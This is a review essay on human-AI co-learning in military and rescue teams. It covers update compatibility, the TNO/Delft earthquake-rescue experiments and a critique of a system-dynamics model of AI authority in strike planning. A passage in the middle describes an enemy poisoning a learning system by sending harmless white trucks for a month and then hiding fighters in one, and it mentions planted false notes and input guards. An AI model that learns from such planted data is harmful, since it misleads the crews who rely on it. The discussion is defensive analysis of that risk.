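Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In their experiments, people learned when to trust an AI adviser, and an update that made the adviser more accurate could nevertheless make the team perform worse. The reason was that the new version made mistakes where people had learned to rely on the old one. They measured how well an update preserves people's experience with a compatibility score:

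compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right.

In an invented example, a program judges whether 50 bridges and 50 fords are safe to cross. The old version is always right about bridges but often wrong about fords, so the crew accepts its advice on bridges and sends a scout, who is always right, to check every ford.

| Version | Right about bridges | Right about fords | Program alone | Program with this crew |
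|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| New | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 93 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The program judges 13 more crossings correctly, but the team gets five more wrong, and a wrong answer about a bridge could mean losing a truck and its driver. If the new version is still right about the 30 fords that the old one judged correctly, its compatibility is 75 ÷ 80, or about 94%. Even with that high score, the team misses all five new errors because they are at bridges, where nobody is checking the program's answers.

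Bansal and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining on three prediction tasks: whether offenders would reoffend, whether hospital patients would die and whether borrowers would repay. It did not reliably produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new mistakes, so that the program minimises

L + λD,

where *L* is its usual measure of error, *D* is its error on the cases that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much those cases matter. A larger *λ* protects the crew's habits, sometimes at the cost of overall accuracy.

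Alternatively, someone could tell the crew what has changed. If the crew then sent its scouts to the bridges and accepted the program's advice on fords, it would get 98 crossings right with the same number of scouting trips. The fall from 100 to 95 is therefore an argument against updating the program without telling the crew, not against learning on both sides. But the crew has to learn the new pattern before the next update replaces it, which may be impossible if the program changes every night.

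### Whether learning by one side is enough

Zhao and colleagues describe a system in which only the machine adapts. An AI guide directs a person through a damaged building in a simulated rescue. The guide tracks the person's path and estimates the probability that they are heading for the right victim. If the estimate is above 0.8, the next instruction is more abstract, such as "Go to Office A". If it is below 0.3, the guide switches to simpler directions, such as turning right and walking four steps.

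The simple directions can get someone who doesn't know the building to a victim, but the guide isn't meant to teach them the layout, so they may be lost if it fails. The method also assumes that people follow every instruction they understand. If a soldier left the route to avoid gunfire, the guide would treat this as confusion and give simpler directions back towards the gunfire. The guide needs to learn from the soldier why the route was wrong.

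Having only the person learn is a much more serious alternative. Flathmann and McNeese, in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, ran an experiment with 60 participants and found that people adapted around their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. Training can help people adapt. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), people who received early guidance on using an AI partner formed more robust teams than people who learned at their own pace, and their teams tended to score higher. An army could therefore keep its software stable and spend the money on training crews, which would be simpler and probably safer.

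Defenders of co-learning can reply that people adapt around a fault without removing it. A crew whose vehicle stops at every puddle can allow extra time, but the stops will still delay it. People can also settle for a poor routine. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa in which a robot estimated how willing a person was to adapt, and used this to decide whether to guide them towards a better strategy. People were more likely to adapt to this robot than to one trained by another method.

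These replies show only that one-sided learning sometimes leaves a team slower or worse than it could be, not that it can't work. This premise is probably the weakest of the four. The case for co-learning is strongest when each partner knows something the other doesn't, as when the soldier knows about the gunfire and the guide knows the building. Even then, the soldier could simply report the gunfire, and the guide would have to *learn* from the report only if the same problem was likely to recur.

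### Whether a team can learn safely in service

Testers approve a particular version of a system. If ten vehicles start with the same software and each learns from its own crew, the army will soon have ten different systems, none exactly the version the testers approved. SERC acknowledges that testing will have to adapt to co-learning, and that most current engineering practice was not designed for systems with this kind of life cycle and does not support them.

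The enemy can also choose what the team learns, and doesn't need to break into a computer to do it. Suppose an armed group sends harmless white trucks down the same road every day for a month. The software learns to ignore white trucks, and so do the soldiers, who take the lack of an alert as confirmation. Then the group puts fighters in one of the trucks.

At the Army workshop, Margaret Loper of the Georgia Tech Research Institute presented a way to defend against deceptive data with several algorithms instead of one. An "input guard" is meant to stop a system from training on such data, and further guards verify its predictions. These guards might catch an image altered to fool the software. The white trucks would be harder to catch, because for a month every image is genuine and every "harmless" label is correct.

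Van den Bosch and colleagues (2019) consider it a great advantage that software assistants can share what they know with all other assistants almost instantly. But a false lesson would spread just as fast, so a mistake learned in one team could affect many others.

The most practical reply is to let the system learn only between missions. During a mission, it records events, including the crew's corrections, but its software does not change. At the after-action review, the crew and the system propose lessons. Engineers then test the changed version on a standard set of cases, check that it is compatible with the old one, and look for lessons drawn from only one source or road. If they approve the change, the crew practises with the new version before using it. Hamouche and colleagues propose a "sandbox" for such practice, where operators can try out strategies without affecting the real network.

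This still counts as co-learning, because the definition requires learning over time, not constantly. But it loses some of the speed that made co-learning attractive. If the enemy changes tactics on the first day of a three-day relief operation, the soldiers can adapt that afternoon, while the software may be unable to adapt until the operation ends.

Armed forces could also limit what a system may learn. They might let a vehicle learn how far ahead its crew likes it to drive, but not which vehicles count as hostile. With a language model, the team could store lessons as written notes instead of retraining the model. The crew could then read the notes, which are easier to inspect than a network's weights, and delete bad ones. But an enemy might plant false notes, and the model might apply a true one where it does not fit.

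Engineers can also keep the old version and restore it if an update goes wrong, but that repairs only the software. A crew that has spent a month learning to ignore white trucks will keep ignoring them until someone retrains the crew too.

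## What experiments on co-learning have found

The most direct tests of co-learning come from the Dutch research institute TNO and Delft University of Technology. They built a simulated search-and-rescue task set in a village after an earthquake. A person at a laptop works with a virtual robot to search the buildings and carry victims to a command post. The Dutch Ministry of Defence commissioned the first experiment, according to TNO's *Human-AI Co-Learning*, but nothing in the task is specifically military.

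The researchers give each partner knowledge that the other lacks, then test whether learning design patterns help close the gaps. In software, a design pattern is a standard solution, such as a drop-down menu, to a recurring problem. A learning design pattern is a standard interaction for a recurring problem in a team, such as one member not understanding what another has just done. Its description covers when to use it, its expected benefits and its risks. The risks of a robot's explanation, for example, are that a person might draw the wrong conclusion from it and that reading it takes time away from the mission.

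### The 2022 experiment with a hidden operator

Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, recruited 35 people to work with a robot on an earthquake rescue task, and analysed the results of 31. Only the robot could clear a blocked entrance, and only the human could treat victims. When a second earthquake struck partway through, participants knew that the team had to inspect nearby buildings again, but the robot carried on with its old plan. A researcher in another room was controlling the robot according to a strict protocol, and none of the participants seems to have suspected this.

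After the first run, 16 participants worked through two learning design patterns, while the other 15 went straight to the second run. In the first pattern, named SitRep after the military situation report, participants asked why the robot had gone to the wrong building, and a display listed the beliefs, goals and intentions behind the move. In the second pattern, they wrote an if-then rule and saw how it would change the robot's behaviour. Thirteen of the 16 wrote a correct rule.

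The second run included another earthquake. When the run ended, all 16 could correctly explain how the robot had behaved after the earthquake, compared with 6 of the other 15. Their explanations were also more detailed, though partly in words from the SitRep display. Fifteen of the 16 remembered which building the robot had gone to, compared with 12 of the 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

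Both groups worked faster and saved more victims in the second run, but the patterns brought no extra improvement. The average score for saved victims rose from 7.27 to 7.95 with the patterns and from 6.70 to 8.05 without them. The group without the patterns gained more because it had started lower. That gap appeared before the researchers treated the groups differently, and they attributed it to chance.

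However, this experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from teaching the robot. In the second run, the hidden operator made the robot respond correctly to the earthquake in both groups, so participants got the same improved partner whether they had written a good rule or none at all. Nine of the 16 people who had used the patterns remarked that the robot had got better, compared with two of the other 15, so the patterns did at least draw attention to the change.

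Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggest that knowing about the second earthquake affected too little of the task to change the result. They also think many participants saw the robot as a tool to supervise, since it worked efficiently without them and they sent it few commands. This second explanation is a concern for co-learning in armed forces, because the soldiers in the US Army surveys didn't see autonomous weapons as teammates either.

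### Four gaps in the 2025 version

For their 2025 study, van den Bosch and colleagues rebuilt the task and replaced the hidden operator with software. They created four knowledge gaps, two for the human and two for the robot. The robot "knows" something here if its program takes it into account.

| Situation | Who knows at the start | What the other has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on the paths | Human | Mud slows movement, so it is better to go round |
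| Severely wounded victims | Human | Two have to carry the stretcher |
| A coming earthquake | Robot | Shelter in a doorway or move slowly for a while afterwards |
| Jammed doors | Robot | Two have to lift the door away |

The partner with the relevant knowledge first gives a behavioural cue. For example, shortly before an earthquake, the robot goes and stands in the nearest doorway. The 22 participants in the "emergent learning" group had to learn from such cues alone, while the 23 in the "intentional learning" group could also receive three kinds of prompt.

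If a participant in the second group hadn't sought shelter after about five seconds, the robot sent an explanation that it was taking shelter from an upcoming earthquake. After another five seconds, it sent an assignment, asking the participant to walk to the nearest doorway. Five seconds later, headquarters prompted the participant to reflect on why the robot was standing still. The prompts stopped once the participant responded.

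Participants could also teach the robot. Any participant could stand beside a severely wounded victim until the robot came to help. Those in the intentional group could also choose a message from a menu, either explaining that it took two to carry such victims or just asking for help.

The 45 participants came from a database of volunteers and from the Netherlands Defence Academy, and 80% were under 35. They watched an instruction video, completed two training scenarios and then faced all four gaps in a test scenario. Van den Bosch and colleagues don't report separate results for participants from the academy, so the study can't show whether people with military training learn differently.

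### What the prompts taught people

The prompts clearly helped people learn about earthquakes, but had less effect elsewhere. A red cross appeared on the figure of anyone who failed to take shelter in time, and one of the questions was when this happened.

| What participants noticed or knew | Cues only | Cues and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mud slowed the robot down | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| The robot would walk through mud at first | 8 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
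| The robot didn't know that two had to carry severely wounded victims | 14 of 22 | 14 of 23 |
| When the red cross appeared | 3 of 22 | 11 of 20 |
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Where the robot would take shelter | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Where to take shelter themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |

The differences in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. Nearly everyone in both groups learned how to deal with jammed doors, so that difference can't be used to judge the prompts.

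These figures come from the study's tables, which don't always match its text. In the text, eight and nine people noticed that the robot didn't know about carrying, but these look like the table's counts of people who did *not* notice, with the groups swapped. For noticing the slow robot, the text gives 15 of 22 and 8 of 23, although its percentages fit the table. In the table, eight people in the prompted group ordered the robot to help carry a victim and three explained why it should, but the text reverses these numbers. None of these discrepancies changes which group learned more.

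The result for the red cross leaves out three people in the prompted group, apparently because they never noticed the cross. Counting them as wrong gives 11 of 23 correct, which is still far better than 3 of 22.

People who had only cues often noticed the right thing but misread it. Many thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. Eleven took the shaking screen as a warning of the earthquake, which had already begun by then. One participant saw the robot walk through mud and concluded that only robots were allowed to. A soldier could easily make up a similar explanation for a strange move by an uncrewed vehicle, and might never find out that it was wrong.

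The earthquake results probably overstate how well the prompted group understood the robot. The robot had told some of them that it was taking shelter from a coming earthquake, so they could answer several of the questions by remembering that message. Predicting the route of a robot that hadn't yet learned about mud required more inference, and the prompted group's advantage on those predictions could have been due to chance.

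### What the prompts cost, and what they didn't improve

The prompted group found the task more mentally demanding, rating it 9.74 on average on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 6.64 for the group that received only cues. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra effort came from learning and might help later. It could also have come from reading and answering more messages. If learning was the cause, the effort should fall once people have learned what they need and the prompts stop, but the experiment was too short to check this.

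The two groups gave similar ratings for their trust in the robot, the smoothness and usefulness of the collaboration, and their sense of being a team. The prompted group said they paid more attention to the robot's messages, but not to its behaviour. Most people rushed through the main questionnaire and rarely used the ends of its scales, so small differences may not have shown up.

Most measures of performance showed no clear gain either. People in the prompted group crossed an average of 18.2 mud tiles and their robots 1.2, compared with 24 and 4 in the other group. Neither difference was significant. The researchers dropped the number of victims saved as a measure because every team finished the mission and so saved the same number.

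The one exception was that earthquakes caught people in the prompted group outside shelter less often, with an average of 8.5 hits compared with 11.1. (The study gives the second figure as 11.4 elsewhere, but the difference is significant either way.) So the prompts improved one behaviour but didn't make the team measurably better at rescuing people.

### Only the human half of co-learning

The main limit of the 2025 study is that the robot's learning was scripted. When a participant stood beside a severely wounded victim for long enough, the robot came to help, and after they had carried one victim together it always remembered that the job needed two. It couldn't learn something false, forget what it had learned or pick up a particular partner's habits. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that the learning was scripted and call the study a first step towards research on two-way learning.

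This may also have hidden part of the benefit of teaching. Participants could teach the robot about carrying just by standing still next to a victim, which everyone in the prompted group and 96% of the other group did. The robot could therefore learn this in nearly every team, even if no one explained it.

The experiment shows how people learn from a machine that *appears* to be learning. It doesn't test the main worry about military co-learning, which is that a system might learn something false from its crew or from the enemy. People also had only five preset messages to choose from. With a language model as a partner, they could have explained anything, including things that weren't true.

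### Why better understanding didn't improve performance

The best-supported explanation is that the task was easy. Participants called it fairly simple and felt little time pressure, and every team completed it. The instructions warned that victims would get worse if rescuers were slow, but the researchers never programmed this. A team that understood its robot poorly could lose a little time in the mud and still achieve the same result.

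A capable AI partner can also hide people's learning if only the team's total output is measured. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes people playing the cooking game Overcooked with an AI agent that could do most of the work alone. Over time, people delivered a growing share of the dishes, but the team's total didn't noticeably change.

The rescue teams may also have had too little time together for a difference to appear. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with one of two kinds of AI teammate for five weeks. Teams with the "supportive" agent began with lower ratings of their collaboration than teams with the "cognitive" agent but ended with higher ones, so a single session at the start would have favoured the cognitive agent. These were ratings, not performance scores, so they show only that results can change over time. The rescue teams might still have performed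 equally well after months together.

More time working with an AI may not help unless people can see the results of their choices. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses 74 studies that compared human-AI teams with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Explanations from the AI were associated with better team performance when people also received feedback on outcomes, and with worse performance when they didn't. Other differences between the experiments could explain this pattern, but it suggests that a rescue task in which delays never harm the victims is a poor setting for learning which explanations matter.

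Van den Bosch and colleagues could have missed some modest effects because their sample was small. With groups of 22 and 23 people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. The difference in mud crossings was about 0.4 standard deviations, and reliably detecting one that size would take roughly 110 people per group. Even if a larger study confirmed a modest benefit, armed forces would still need to know whether it is worth the extra mental load.

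Finally, the theory that understanding a partner makes a team perform better could be wrong. Two experiments in a row have found gains in understanding without a general gain in performance. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues point out that earlier research had found the two to be correlated, but good teams may understand each other better *because* they have worked well together.

The earthquake result is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because people who knew when and where to shelter were hit less often. The gain may have disappeared because a hit slowed them only temporarily, while walking to a doorway and waiting there also took time. Understanding probably helps only when it changes a decision that affects the outcome. For example, knowing that a vehicle stops when dust covers a camera doesn't help a convoy crew on a wet road.

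Researchers could separate these explanations by using a task in which ignorance hurts performance, such as a simulated rescue where victims die if rescuers are slow. They could give teams several sessions over a few weeks and then remove the prompts. If the teams that had been prompted still did no better, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Robots that do learn

Van Zoelen used a different rescue task to study robots that learn for themselves. A person and a robot have to free a victim from a pile of rocks. The robot can lift or break large rocks but doesn't initially know which others will fall as a result. The person can lift only small rocks but can use common sense to judge which rocks are likely to fall on the victim. The robot learns during the task by trial and error, using rewards for good results.

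These teams worked one way for a while, then switched suddenly when something in the task changed, so they didn't improve smoothly. The patterns appeared both in what people did and in what the robot had learned, which is much better evidence that both sides learned than the scripted robot could provide. Robots also seemed to learn better when their partners adapted more, although a robot that is learning well may be easier to adapt to. But the partners often couldn't keep a useful pattern going, and some teams never performed well.

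Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*, moved from on-screen tasks to a physical robot that learned to hand over an object. *A Method for Embodied Co-Learning in Interdependent Human-Robot Teams* studied the same kind of task with six participants and found co-learning in three of the six teams. This shows that co-learning can happen, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often.

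In the last experiment of the thesis, people could use an interface to write down a pattern that worked and share it with the robot, which then used the pattern whenever it applied. Teams with this interface improved more over time than teams without it, and people rated the collaboration much more highly. But the advantage didn't last in more complex situations. People also began using the interface to give the robot orders, and people and robot stopped adapting to each other.

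Van Zoelen treats this as a problem for co-learning, though a commander might well prefer it. It suggests that the features armed forces would want for control could push teams away from co-learning and towards ordinary instruction.

### Robots that remember earlier collaborations

Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026), in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, tested whether one team's experience could help another. They collected 209 patterns that people had written down in earlier rock-clearing experiments and used software to sort them into five groups. They then loaded the most typical pattern from the group with the highest success rate into the robot's memory before pairing it with a new partner.

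Twenty students then played eight rounds each. Teams with the preloaded robot rescued the victim in 41.3% of rounds, compared with 25.7% in an earlier study where the robot started with no memory. They also took about 11% less time. In the first round, when people had had little chance to learn, the success rate was 55%, compared with 0% in the earlier study.

The figures below are averages of the round-by-round results, so they don't show the sharp change halfway through, when a brown rock appeared that could make rescue impossible if the team handled it badly.

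| Rounds | Success without the memory | Success with the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 32% | 68% |
| 5 to 8 | 19% | 15% |

The memory helped in rounds 5 and 6, but in rounds 7 and 8 success fell from about 24% to 8%, and harm to the victim more than doubled. Kim and colleagues think the robot was applying a lesson from easier rounds to harder ones, where it no longer worked. A military routine learned in training could fail the same way.

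The remembered "collaboration pattern" was also very simple. It told the robot to pick up a large rock from the top of the pile and drop it on the right, and included no human action. A programmer who knew the task might have written the same instruction quickly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with a pattern chosen by an expert or at random, so the experiment can't show that any benefit came from remembering a *collaboration*. The comparison was also with an earlier group, which is weaker evidence than random assignment would have given.

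The robot also did not choose or revise the memory by itself. An officer who reviewed the stored pattern beforehand might have limited it to piles without a brown rock, but only if someone had already encountered a brown rock.

### Better evidence about adaptive AI, and none yet from soldiers

Larger experiments outside the Dutch programme show that teams can perform better when the AI system adapts to its human partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) collected data from 119 people and found that teams scored higher with an agent that adapted to its partner's strategy than with either of two other agents. People also trusted the adaptive agent more than one of the other two. This evidence is stronger than any from the rescue tasks, but it doesn't show what people learned, which is the other half of co-learning.

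*NestRL* (2026) describes an agent trained to work with partners who also adapt to it. In a study with 25 people, teams delivered more over successive episodes, but the people were also getting practice, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the agent contributed. In simulations from the same work, agents that had trained together did much worse with unfamiliar partners, and sometimes failed to coordinate even when both had learned the same overall plan. This is a risk for armed forces because their crews rotate.

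Many experiments in this field are very small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of such research, includes studies with 32, 12 and 1 participants.

No published trial appears to have had soldiers work repeatedly with a learning AI system on a military task. Maathuis and Cools offer a model of co-learning for military operations but report no trial with people. The closest experiment with people is the 2025 rescue study, because some of its participants came from a defence academy. Its teams faced earthquakes and mud, whereas a military opponent may try to work out what a team has learned and exploit it.

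## A simulation model of co-learning in strike planning

Researchers can simulate co-learning without trials by writing down how they think it works and having a computer calculate the consequences. Maathuis and Cools did this in October 2025 for one officer and one AI system that spend an hour assessing whether a planned strike would be lawful. There is little research on co-learning; *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found truly mutual adaptation in only seven.

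### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

Maathuis and Cools use system dynamics, a method of simulating change over time that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester originated. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. If a truck's tank holds 200 litres of fuel and the engine burns 20 litres an hour, the stock after three hours is 140 litres. The computer starts from the initial values, calculates every flow, advances time by a small step, updates the stocks and repeats.

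The method is most useful when stocks affect each other's flows. Wang and Kosowski (2019), in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, define a feedback loop as a closed sequence of causes and effects. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, an officer who trusts a program may use it more and correct it more often, which improves the program and raises the officer's trust further. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when an overloaded officer reduces their workload by handing a task to the program.

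Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simple equation for trust:

change in trust = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ time that trust takes to adjust.

Suppose an officer's trust in a program is 40%, the officer sees it performing at 70%, and the adjustment time is ten minutes. Trust rises by three percentage points a minute at first, then more slowly as the gap closes, and levels off at 70%.

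### Six stocks and five loops

The strike-planning model has six stocks.

| Stock | Starting value | Rate of change, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Human expertise (H) | 0.50 | α₁ × feedback from the AI − β₁C |
| AI competence (A) | 0.40 | α₂ × feedback from the person − β₂σ |
| Shared situation awareness (S) | 0.25 | γ₁ × exchange of updates − γ₂ × gap in observations |
| Trust (T) | 0.40 | δ₁PG − δ₂EQ |
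| AI authority (U) | 0.20 | k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ |
| Cognitive load (C) | 0.30 | θ₁ × task rate − θ₂(1 − U) |

Here σ is the uncertainty of the surroundings, set at 0.35 in the scenario. PG compares the AI's competence with the person's, and EQ appears to be the quality of the AI's explanations, set at 0.75. The other Greek letters and the *k*s are coefficients for the strength of each influence.

The first equation subtracts mental load from the growth of expertise. Oddly, this means that an overloaded officer who gets no feedback loses expertise rather than just failing to learn.

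Maathuis and Cools describe five loops:

- **Co-learning (reinforcing).** Better explanations from the AI help both partners learn faster.
- **Trust and performance (reinforcing).** An AI that exceeds expectations may gain authority and data, which can improve it further.
- **Adjustable autonomy (balancing).** Greater uncertainty lowers the AI's authority.
- **Multi-layered control (balancing).** More authority for the AI brings more supervision, reviews and requests for explanation.
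- **Cognitive load safety (balancing).** When the person's load passes a threshold, the AI loses authority and tasks arrive more slowly.

These loops support four design dimensions: adjustable autonomy, multi-layered control, two-way feedback, and collaborative decision-making. Multi-layered control depends on accountability delays, and collaborative decision-making depends on decision quality, but neither variable has a printed equation. Mental load doesn't appear in the printed authority equation, so the safety loop must rely on a separate rule. The adjustable autonomy "loop" isn't closed, because nothing the team does changes the uncertainty.

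### Proportionality and the invented strike

Under the laws of war, even an attack on a military target can be unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In a proportionality assessment, planners judge before an attack whether the expected harm would be excessive.

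*The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how the rule applies to cyber attacks. Planners must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects on patients if an attack on a shared network cuts off a hospital. In the ICRC's view, they must also count civilian systems that an attack disables without physically damaging. They can weigh this harm only against military advantage, not political gains or speculative benefits. If a cyber attack and an air attack hit the same objective together, planners consider the advantage of the attack as a whole.

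The legal standard for foreseeability is that of a "reasonable commander", someone with military training and experience who uses the available information in good faith. There is no formula for deciding what harm is excessive, and CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that the decision allows a "fairly broad margin of judgement". If it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

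In the invented scenario, a joint force wants to neutralise an air-defence network in a coastal city. It would exploit an unknown software flaw to disable the network's command servers for 60 minutes, giving crewed aircraft time to enter the airspace and suppress the defences. Because military and civilian services share infrastructure, the attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt ship traffic control. The AI supplies graphs, with confidence bounds, of what might happen under different choices, while the officer marks ethical constraints and the civilian systems at risk.

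The team weighs the benefit of suppressing the network without firing weapons against civilian outages that exceed "legal thresholds". The law sets no such numerical threshold. If the team counts the advantage of letting the aircraft in, it should presumably also count any civilians the aircraft might harm.

### Why authority rises from the start

The scenario gives values for everything in the authority equation, so its first step is easy to check:

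0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18.

The AI's authority therefore initially rises by 0.18 per unit of time, but the paper doesn't state the unit. At that rate, authority would grow from 0.20 to 0.38 over the whole session if the unit is an hour, and would reach 1 in under five minutes if the unit is a minute.

The last two terms cancel exactly, so at this level of shared awareness any positive trust raises authority. Uncertainty alone can't reverse this, because authority would still grow by 0.0175 even if σ rose to 1, presumably the top of its scale.

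That conflicts with the scenario's oversight policy, under which authority may rise only as trust and shared awareness converge, and must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. The equation adds trust to awareness, so an officer with enough trust would hand authority to the AI even if they shared no awareness. Multiplying the two would be closer to the policy, because authority could then rise only if both were above zero.

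The equation also omits the AI's competence, so an incompetent system gains authority as fast as a competent one if the officer trusts them equally. Maathuis and Cools call the trust stock "trust calibration", but it behaves like a plain amount of trust. In Clare's equation, by contrast, trust moves towards the capability the operator perceives.

### Two signs that contradict the text

In the equation for mental load, Maathuis and Cools describe 1 − U as the share of work that people still do by hand, and the term containing it as the relief that autonomy provides. But the equation subtracts this term, so more manual work lowers the load, and a person would get no relief if the AI did everything.

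*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) found evidence against this in a simulated rescue with robots. People who more often steered the robots by hand reported greater time pressure, although their overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly.

Reversing the sign would expose another problem. In the cognitive load safety loop, the AI loses authority when the officer is overloaded. If manual work adds to the load, the loop gives the officer even more to do, and only a slower flow of tasks can protect them. With the sign as printed, the loop does reduce the load, but only because manual work lowers load in the model.

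The trust equation subtracts explanation quality (EQ), so better explanations reduce trust. According to the text, this term is meant to keep people from relying on opaque or poorly justified recommendations. The minus sign would make sense if EQ meant the lack of a good explanation, with a value of 0.25 instead of 0.75. As printed, the equation lowers trust even when a good explanation shows that the advice is sound, though a good explanation can rightly lower trust when it exposes bad advice.

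### What could cause the collapse

In the first half hour of the simulation, both partners learn, their understanding of the mission converges, the AI gains authority gradually and mental load stays below the overload threshold. Then trust collapses, the AI abruptly loses authority and the proportionality score turns negative. The score is positive for 44% of the planning window, or about 26 minutes of the hour.

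Maathuis and Cools link the collapse to uncertainty of 0.35, but the scenario starts at that value, and they leave connecting uncertainty to a live feed for future versions. If uncertainty never changes, it can't be a new shock halfway through. It also has no direct effect on trust in the printed equations, though it could slowly erode the AI's competence until the AI compares badly with the officer.

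The questionable sign in the trust equation is another candidate. Suppose that PG is the AI's competence minus the officer's (0.40 − 0.50) and that both trust coefficients are 0.5 per hour, an invented value. Trust would then initially change by

0.5 × (−0.10) − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.425 per hour,

and at that rate would run out in just under an hour. With a plus sign before explanation quality, it would rise by 0.325 per hour instead. One sign could decide whether the team appears to succeed or fail.

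Even a total loss of trust wouldn't explain the abrupt withdrawal of authority. If trust fell to zero and shared awareness stayed at 0.25, authority would stay constant. If both fell to zero, authority would drop by 0.0875 per unit of time, less than half as fast as it first rose. A faster drop requires a negative stock or a rule outside the printed equations, such as the load threshold. The paper gives only three of the model's thirteen coefficients and no formula for the score, so readers can't rerun the simulation to find out which it was.

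### What the 44% means

The proportionality score has a more basic problem than the missing formula. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls below zero when the AI loses that authority. But the advantage of this strike is that it lets aircraft get past the air defences. If the plan and its expected effects stay the same, the strike can't become disproportionate just because the officer stops trusting the software.

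A better model would let authority affect how quickly and accurately the team estimates advantage and harm, while the actual advantage and harm would depend on the strike. A commander can't use the current model's 44% figure to determine how often such a strike would be lawful, or how often a real team would judge it correctly.

Maathuis and Cools conclude that the results show the model is effective and useful. They point out that it reproduces expected doctrine, in which authority decreases under uncertainty and safety loops respond to workload. But they built both behaviours into the model, so seeing them in the output is a check on the programming and provides little evidence about real teams. They also say that the model quantifies the trade-off between aggressive delegation and legal robustness. Measuring that trade-off would require several runs with different amounts of delegation,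 but they report only one scenario.

The claim is more reasonable if "effective" just means that the model runs and can represent the interactions its designers care about. The model isn't evidence that co-learning improves strike planning. The simulation used no human data, and the paper reports no comparison with the co-learning loop switched off, so even the simulated benefit of co-learning is unknown.

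### What a model without data is good for

In *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, Richardson defends system dynamics models built on little hard data. Writing down a precise hypothesis, even with assumed numbers, can show what kinds of outcomes are possible. To earn confidence, the modeller should run many scenarios, explain which loops cause which behaviour, and test rival explanations. Richardson's 13-page paper on the growth of a research field included eleven simulations.

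A few extra runs, with explanation quality set to zero and then to one, would take little effort and show whether good explanations destroy trust in the code's calculations as they do in the printed equation. Armed forces could use a corrected model to compare ways of taking authority back from an AI. Taking it back in one step might overload the officer, while doing so gradually would leave a doubtful system in charge for longer. The simulation couldn't settle which approach is better, but it could show which delays matter most and therefore what to measure in an exercise.

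### Models that researchers have tested on people

Clare's model simulates one operator supervising several uncrewed vehicles while scheduling software directs them to search an area. When the search falls short of expectations, the operator trusts the software less and intervenes more, which usually improves the search. But once the operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, further interventions become less effective and can make the search worse.

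Clare checked that the units matched in every equation and that halving or doubling the time step didn't change the results. The simulated team never covered more than 100% of the area, even with the vehicles' search speed at twelve times its normal value. Clare then compared the model with three sets of experimental data, including one from a different simulator, and used the model to predict the result of a new experiment. Frequent video-game players tended to trust the software too much. Those Clare primed to trust it less at the start performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more, and the model had predicted this effect accurately.

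Wang and Kosowski rebuilt Clare's model and obtained similar outputs from the same inputs. Nobody could do the same for the strike-planning model from its paper alone.

Gao and colleagues divided robot operators into three groups by how often they took manual control. By changing only the operators' initial trust and how quickly it adjusted, they got their model to match the average number of victims each group found to within 2.3%. But they chose those values to fit the same data, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model was less accurate about how often operators took control. It explained between 20% and 81% of the variation over time, though the group with the lowest figure varied little.

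*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) fitted a trust model to one session and tested it on another. The 51 participants supervised simulated robots looking for survivors and reported whenever their trust changed. The study classed about 59% of them as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic, losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly, and 8% as optimistic, with the opposite pattern. The model keeps trust between 0 and 100%, while the printed strike-planning equations have no such limits.

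For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, a shared group model had smaller worst prediction errors than models fitted to each individual. An AI system might therefore do better to identify an officer's type than to build a personal model from one session. However, the fitted equations may not make sense. Taken literally, the coefficients for the pessimistic group mean that trust falls when the robots perform better.

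Other work suggests what the strike-planning model should include. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes three regularities in how trust changes: it depends on its previous level, failures affect it more than successes, and it tends to settle over repeated interactions. The strike-planning model's trust equation, as printed, contains nothing that would produce the last two. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people who see colleagues using AI without checking it become less likely to check it themselves, and the habit can spread. A real strike-planning cell has several members, so one officer's trust may depend partly on what the others do.

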